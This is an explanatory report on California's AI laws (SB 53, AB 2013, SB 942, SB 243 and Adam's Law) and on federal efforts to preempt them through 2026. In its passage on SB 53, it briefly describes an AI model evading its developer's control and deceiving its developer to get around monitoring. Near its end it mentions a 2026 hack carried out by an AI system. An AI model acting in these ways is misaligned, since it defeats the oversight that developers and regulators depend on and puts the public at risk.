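# California's AI laws and the state's defense of them against federal preemption

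## How Washington has tried to override state AI laws

According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California has enacted more regulations on artificial intelligence since 2016 than any other state. Four of its laws are at the center of a dispute with Washington. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, SB 942 requires labels on AI-made content, and SB 243 protects users of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can sustain a social relationship with a person. President Donald Trump and some members of Congress want a single federal policy to displace such state laws, arguing that fifty different sets of rules burden AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB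 53, have led California's defense. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute overriding any of the four laws.

### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Lawyers call it preemption when a valid federal law displaces a state one, and they distinguish three forms.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from enacting or enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

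Conflict preemption does not require such a sentence. A federal law overrides a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, federal rules require generic drugs to carry the same warning label as the brand-name product. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients argued that state law required generic drug makers to give a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules overrode state law because a company could not use both labels.

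Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to add their own rules. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that the federal government occupies that field, but it upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants because the state had justified the halt on the economics of nuclear waste, not on safety.

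Conflict and field preemption both depend on comparing a state law with existing federal law. Little federal law covers AI companies' safety plans or training data, so opponents of the state laws have worked hard to get an express preemption clause from Congress. Such a clause usually comes with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. Much of the bargaining since 2025 has been over which laws to list.

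A president cannot supply the missing statute by executive order, because an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and the Supremacy Clause does not rank a president's policy preferences above state law. An agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency. As a result, state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen told its clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

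### The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt was in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. This provision, here called the 2025 moratorium, covered enforcement, so it would have blocked existing state laws as well as future ones. A narrow savings clause mainly exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The moratorium did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

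The Senate planned to pass the budget bill under a procedure that avoids the filibuster but allows only provisions with a real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state laws would not have qualified. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it to require states to hold off enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new funds under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet in underserved areas. This was no longer formally preemption, because a state could refuse the money and keep its laws.

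Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version of the provision with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision. Opposition was somewhat weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed but did not give up on the idea.

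House Republican leaders tried again that November, seeking to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Congress passes the bill every year, so lawmakers try to add proposals to it that could not pass alone. Trump publicly backed the effort. By early December, Majority Leader Steve Scalise had conceded that the bill would not include preemption, so no preemption clause came to a vote. Trump signed his own executive order about a week later.

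### The December 2025 order

Trump made three complaints about state AI laws in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said they form a patchwork of fifty regimes that is hard on start-ups, push companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The only law he singled out was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. He called on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave federal agencies a series of tasks in the meantime.

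Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force can sue on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that the Attorney General otherwise judges it unlawful. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, observed that the last ground does not limit which legal theories the task force can use. But the task force still has to persuade a judge, and inconsistency with the president's policy is not itself a reason for a court to strike down a law.

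Section 4 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. The order does not define "onerous." At a minimum, the evaluation had to cover laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include several of California's laws, which work largely by requiring companies to publish information. A March 2026 S&P Global report included a prediction that Colorado's law and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act were among the likeliest targets. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought it unclear whether the evaluation would include SB 243.

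Under section 5, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the money not needed for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". California's BEAD allocation is about $1.86 billion, but the condition applies only to what is left after construction. Section 5 also required every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could restrict them to states that either pass no conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce existing ones while the grant runs.

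The remaining two agency tasks concern preemption itself. Section 7 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when its governing statute preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning is a form of conflict preemption. A developer cannot obey both a state rule that pushes it to make a model give a false answer and a federal law that forbids deceiving consumers. The argument's weak point is its assumption that some state laws require false answers. Courts are also free to reject the policy statement, which gives only the agency's reading of the law.

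Section 6 of the order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order bears most directly on laws like SB 53, because a federal disclosure rule could displace a state one. Its legal basis is shaky, because no statute expressly gives the FCC authority over AI models, and an agency cannot preempt state law in a field Congress never assigned to it.

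The order also has a list of exemptions, but they limit only the recommendation for a preemptive federal law that Section 8 told the president's advisers to draft for Congress. That recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on the state government's own purchasing and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". Nothing in sections 3 to 7 stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. The list is easy to misread. ZwillGen's summary, for example, is too broad in describing child safety as carved out of the federal preemption efforts in general.

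The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever published its list of state laws, and other steps depend on it. Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that the process is sequential, with Commerce identifying laws before it refers them for litigation. The broadband condition applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it. However, the task force can sue without the list, since the order mentions listed laws as only some of those the task force may challenge.

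The order has had limited effect as a deterrent. States had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global reported. Six months after the signing, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were "increasingly" regulating AI while Congress had stalled. Legislators had, however, retreated from broad bills, such as those holding developers accountable for bias, in favor of narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and the prevention of catastrophes. Levy attributes the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry, so Trump can't be credited with all of it.

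### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the recommendation that section 8 called for. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and in particular to keep states from regulating the development of AI, which it treated as an interstate matter. States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud, their zoning rules, and control of their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. These recommendations did not change any state's law, but their distinction between developing AI and using it reappeared in what followed.

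On June 4 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from crafting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban on enforcement would again have covered existing laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal requirements. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan covering catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, issue safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to a center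 in the Commerce Department and submit to audits by licensed outside organizations.

The trade pleased few people at first. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner quoted Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Preemption divides Republicans, which helps explain why it kept failing while they controlled both houses.

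Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising. On July 23 they introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. The full text, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), is worth reading closely because the preemption clause is so different. Under section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

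- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to government of safety and security incidents

The clause covers much less than the June draft did, but it lasts longer. The three-year limit is gone, and section 9 has no expiry date. Describing the preemption as "narrowed" tends to obscure this change.

It is unclear whether the clause reaches laws already in force. The word "enforce" suggests that it does, but "new" could be read as covering only duties that a state adds after the federal act takes effect. The sponsors evidently intend the wider reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53 and two similar laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the summary is not law, and a state defending its statute would certainly argue for the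 narrower reading in court.

Section 9's savings clause protects four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on the use or deployment of AI (consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and so on), laws specifically protecting minors, and rules on state governments' own use of AI. The clause protects use and deployment rules only if they put no substantive duties on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A rule that fails this condition is still preempted only if it falls within one of the three preempted areas.

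In exchange, the bill would create a fairly demanding federal regime. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, counted with its affiliates over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Very large developers must also retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, which appears to conflict with the White House's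 advice in March.

States would lose the power to write rules in these areas but could help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general who opts in would receive audit reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. But the state would normally have to give notice before suing, the US Attorney General could intervene, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's suit on hold. The enforcement role is a real concession to a state that complains of federal inaction, though the state would be enforcing standards that federal officials can loosen.

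The revisions won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to Trahan's office. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the same office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Endorsements collected by a sponsor don't represent opinion generally, but even these include reservations. Bullock thought the bill would be hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted assurance that state laws would not be preempted before their federal replacements were ready. This gap is serious because Section 9 has no delay of its own, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write key rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

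The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately on AI.

Senators had meanwhile been working on their own proposal. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An override would ordinarily cover existing laws, though how many depends on the subjects it names and on its savings clause. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also had a frontier AI framework under discussion in October. Londono (2026),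 in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework would do good only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". On this view, federal duties without preemption would only add another set of rules to those of the fifty states.

House plans that appeared in November would instead keep stronger state laws. They would make the federal standard a floor that states can build on, while the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling in its three areas. On November 19, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Beyer released an outline for "sweeping, bipartisan" AI safety legislation. The outline has no statutory text, so it is not yet clear whether the legislation would preserve state laws as promised.

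### The next Congress

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

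A repeat of the 2025 moratorium now looks unlikely because Democratic leaders decide what comes to a vote. Trump can veto a federal floor, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, far more than the Democrats have. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. The plausible federal law is therefore a compromise that gives the president some preemption and Congress real duties for the largest developers. SB 53 is the California law closest to those duties and the one most likely to be preempted in such a deal. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

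## What the four California laws require and which federal proposals would reach them

Recent federal proposals distinguish between developing an AI model and using one, so whether a preemption clause reaches a California law depends on what that law regulates. SB 53 and AB 2013 mainly concern how companies build models. SB 942 concerns the images, video and audio that AI systems produce, and SB 243 concerns how a finished product interacts with its users. In 2026 the Legislature rewrote SB 942 and part of SB 243.

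### SB 53: safety plans for the most powerful models

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections in June 2025. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

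The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

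Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
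- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Biased decisions, job losses and most harms to individual chatbot users are outside the definition.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or prescribe particular tests.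 Because the state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, companies have a reason to promise little.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers mostly have to report basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from their own internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

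A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This provision therefore would not require a company to report that a foreign government had stolen its most dangerous model if the theft had not led to death or injury.

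SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover their attorney's fees if they win.

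Only the Attorney General can sue over the act's other requirements, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

SB 53 allows developers to satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses this option must declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates state law if it then fails to do so. The option does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports, so a federal rule on those subjects would leave the state duties in place unless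 it preempted them.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Another clause makes it inapplicable "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which the Supremacy Clause already requires. The act itself preempts city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### AB 2013: what went into the training data

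AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, has no size threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it applies to any individual, company or government agency that builds or substantially changes a generative AI system for Californians to use. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore count as a developer, even if it knows little about the original training data.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* mainly requires developers to post documentation about the training data on their websites. They had until January 1, 2026 to do this for systems released since the start of 2022, and must now do it before each new release or substantial modification. The requirement applies whether or not the system is free.

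The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the approximate number and the types of data points. They must disclose whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also describe any cleaning or processing of the data, give the collection period and the dates they first used the datasets, and disclose any use of synthetic data. AB 2013 does not define "high-level", so it is unclear whether "publicly available web pages" adequately describes a source.

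The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity.

AB 2013 does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. That law allows the Attorney General and local prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and few people could show that a missing data summary caused such a loss. The AI company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

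### SB 942: labels on AI-made images, video and audio

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, does not cover AI-generated text. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 law (GovBuddy, *AB 853*, 2025) delayed it until August 2, 2026, when it took effect. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the act's main duties with immediate effect. SB 942 remains in force, but most descriptions of it from before October 2026 are out of date.

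In its August form, the law applied to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers had to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made or altered content. They had to embed a hidden, machine-readable label (a "latent disclosure") in everything the system made. They also had to give users the option of adding a visible label (a "manifest disclosure"), but the law did not require AI-made images to carry one.

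SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so the law now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirmed. It also dropped the visible label. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both laws, argued that visible labels imply that labeled content is suspect and unlabeled content is authentic, whether or not that is true. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) recorded no opposition to the bill in June.

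The enacted text published by CalMatters (2026) still requires a hidden label that conveys the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee, which must then fix the system or stop using it. Systems designed primarily as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.

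The checking tool, now called a "disclosure verification tool", recognizes only its own provider's content, so someone with a suspicious video has to guess which system made it. AB 853 tried to solve this by giving duties to the places where people see such content. From January 1, 2027, it required social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to detect standard hidden labels and show users the information in them. From the same date, sites that host downloadable AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that fail to label their output. Duties for makers of cameras, phones and recorders begin in 2028.

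The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. Users cannot sue under the act.

### SB 243 and Adam's Law: companion chatbots

SB 243 covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and most of its duties began on January 1, 2026. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. A general-purpose assistant could meet this definition even if its maker does not market it as a companion. The law excludes certain video game characters and voice-controlled speakers, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

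If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is not human. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Without such a protocol, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users. These duties protect adults as well as children.

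When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI, and by default it must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made.

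Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not set a fine for the state to collect.

In 2026, the Legislature replaced SB 243's duties toward minors with a separate and far more demanding set of rules in SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must either determine users' ages or give every user the main protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps against them. Default settings for children, which only a parent can change, switch off push notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest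 in a child or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.

Independent child safety audits begin by 2029, though operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of the main safeguards.

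SB 1119 sets no delayed date for deleting the old duties, so under California's usual rule they end on January 1, 2027. Most of the new duties begin on July 1. For those six months, the text of SB 1119 would leave California without the three-hour reminders or the specific rule on sexual content for minors, although the suicide protocol would remain. Newsom signed another law amending SB 243 on the same day as SB 1119 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), and that law may affect the gap.

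### The four laws against the federal proposals

The 2025 moratorium had the widest reach. Goodwin told clients in June 2025 that it would preempt California's AI laws. SB 53 and SB 243 were still bills when the Senate removed the moratorium, but a ten-year bar on enforcement would have applied to them too. The December 2025 order can expose a law to challenge but cannot suspend it by itself. Whether the June 2026 draft would reach a law depends on the phrase "targeting the development of AI models".

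| Law | 2025 moratorium | December 2025 order | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | **Suspended** as a law "regulating" AI models. *Doubtful* for whistleblower protections, which regulate employers. | **Exposed** because it compels disclosure. The order also told the FCC to consider a preemptive disclosure standard. | **Suspended**, because its duties fall on developers of "AI models". *Doubtful* for whistleblower protections. |
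| AB 2013 | **Suspended**. It regulates AI systems specifically, so the exception for general laws does not help. | **Exposed** as a law that may compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. | **Probably suspended**, because training is part of "development". |
| SB 942 | **Suspended** for AI providers. *Doubtful* for camera makers and social media platforms. | **Exposed**, because a label is also a compelled disclosure. | *Doubtful*. The label concerns a system's output, but developers have to build it in. |
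| SB 243 | **Suspended** as far as the state enforces it. *Doubtful* for users' own lawsuits. | **Exposed**. The child safety exemption covers only the proposal for Congress. | **Probably spared**, because it regulates the operation of a chatbot. *Doubtful* for risk assessments under Adam's Law. |

It is unclear whether the moratorium would have blocked users' lawsuits under SB 243. It would have barred states from "enforcing" their AI laws, but SB 243 relies on injured people to enforce it. A chatbot company would have argued that a state court enforces a statute when it awards damages under it. A plaintiff would have answered that Congress had restricted only the states, so residents could still sue. SB 53's whistleblower suits raise the same question.

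A child safety exemption, such as the one the order recommends for a future federal law, would fit SB 243 poorly, because the act's notice that a chatbot is not human, suicide protocol and right to sue all apply to adults too. A court could treat the whole act as a child safety law, or spare only the parts about minors and let federal law displace the rest. SB 1119 makes it more likely that federal law would displace what remains of SB 243, because it moves the duties toward minors into a separate chapter with a much stronger claim to the exemption. But operators that do not check ages must apply many of that chapter's protections to adults, and a challenger would point this out.

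The June draft is hard to apply to SB 942 for another reason. A provider could call the hidden label a design requirement, since its engineers have to build the labeling into the system. California would reply that the law regulates only the images, video and audio the system produces and leaves the provider free to train its model however it likes.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would avoid most of these disputes. It covers only catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. AB 2013's data summaries and SB 942's labels are outside those areas, so both laws would survive. SB 243 and Adam's Law, whose audits concern child safety, would also survive. If the clause reaches existing laws, SB 53 would lose its requirements for safety frameworks, risk summaries in transparency reports, and incident reports. It would probably keep its whistleblower protections, because the clause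 does not mention them.

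## What Wiener, Newsom and Bonta argue, and the replies

Wiener, Newsom and Bonta all opposed the December 2025 order, but they differ somewhat on preemption. Bonta wants states to stay free to go beyond any federal AI law. Wiener has left room for a compromise, and Newsom has mostly attacked the federal government for doing nothing.

### Where each official stands

Bonta has fought preemption since the 2025 moratorium appeared. In May 2025 he and 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, according to California Insider's *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*. He signed another letter with five colleagues in June. When House leaders sought to add preemption to the defense bill that November, he joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposing it. He also wrote to congressional leaders on his own, asking that any federal AI law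 be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025).

Taken literally, this rules out even a federal ceiling as strict as California's own laws, because states could not pass stricter ones later. Bonta argued similarly on privacy in June 2026, when he led 18 attorneys general and state agencies in opposing a federal bill that would replace California's privacy law. But in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (2026), he objected partly because the federal protections were weaker, so his opposition doesn't show what he would do if Congress offered an equal standard.

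Wiener's position is more flexible. On December 11, 2025, hours before Trump signed the order, Wiener was one of 20 state lawmakers who wrote to California's members of Congress. They asked Congress to resist preemption but also offered to help write federal AI legislation (GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*). At a Washington conference in February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, but conceded it was too soon to judge a law that had been in effect for a month (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

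After his election to Congress in November, Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a strong federal AI regulator and opposed "broad" preemption, according to Newsroom America's summary in *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Someone who opposes only broad preemption and wants SB 53 to become national law could accept losing the state version in exchange for an equally strong federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to offering that trade, and Wiener may soon have to decide whether its preemption clause is narrow enough.

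Newsom responded on the day Trump signed the order. Most of his statement, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), concerned motives. He accused Trump and David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, of "running a con". He also argued that federal control would in practice mean no safeguards, because Republicans in Washington had failed to pass even basic consumer protections for AI. This is an objection to preemption without a federal replacement, and it leaves open whether Newsom would give up state rules for good federal ones.

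None of the three treats existing laws as more worth protecting than future ones. Bonta's November letter opposed limits on states' authority "to legislate or regulate", and the state lawmakers objected to any plan that would make legislatures "stand idle". A compromise that spared existing laws and froze new ones would therefore not satisfy them. It would also hurt California more now than in 2025, because the state's own officials think the existing laws are too weak. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI, an omission Wiener called a mistake.

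Wiener and Bonta both described a lawsuit that would follow a federal move, though Bonta sounded more cautious. Wiener promised that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court". Bonta said the day after the signing that "we don't sue until there's action that we can take", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025). His caution did not reflect a reluctance to sue the Trump administration, which his office had already done 49 times that year.

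### Product safety and the power to preempt

Wiener's main constitutional argument is that product safety rules have been "a core pillar of state law for decades". That is true, but Congress has also taken over some of this regulation. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, once a federal safety standard covers a risk, states generally may not keep a different standard for the same risk. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Stockton Democrat, compared the differing AI laws to emissions rules, but California's car emissions standards depend on a waiver that Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act. The tradition supports states acting first but gives them no right to continue once Congress has decided otherwise.

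Sacks argued that the federal government can override state AI laws because it has power over interstate commerce. That argument supports action by Congress well but gives little support to the president acting alone. In LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". He cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules for pork even though they affected farmers in other states.

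Sacks's point that one state should not set policy for the whole country is stronger when applied to rules about how to train models. A chatbot company can show a suicide hotline or a break reminder only to Californians, but a developer can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for them, so a state rule about training would in effect apply in Texas too. A law that prescribed precautions would have this problem. SB 53 mostly avoids it because it makes developers publish what they do and leaves the precautions up to them.

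Bonta has argued, mainly against federal agencies, that only Congress can preempt state laws. In September 2025 the FCC asked whether state AI laws might be "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications services, which the Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids states to do. He and 23 other attorneys general answered in December that AI is an information service outside the FCC's authority, so the agency cannot preempt state laws about it (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)).

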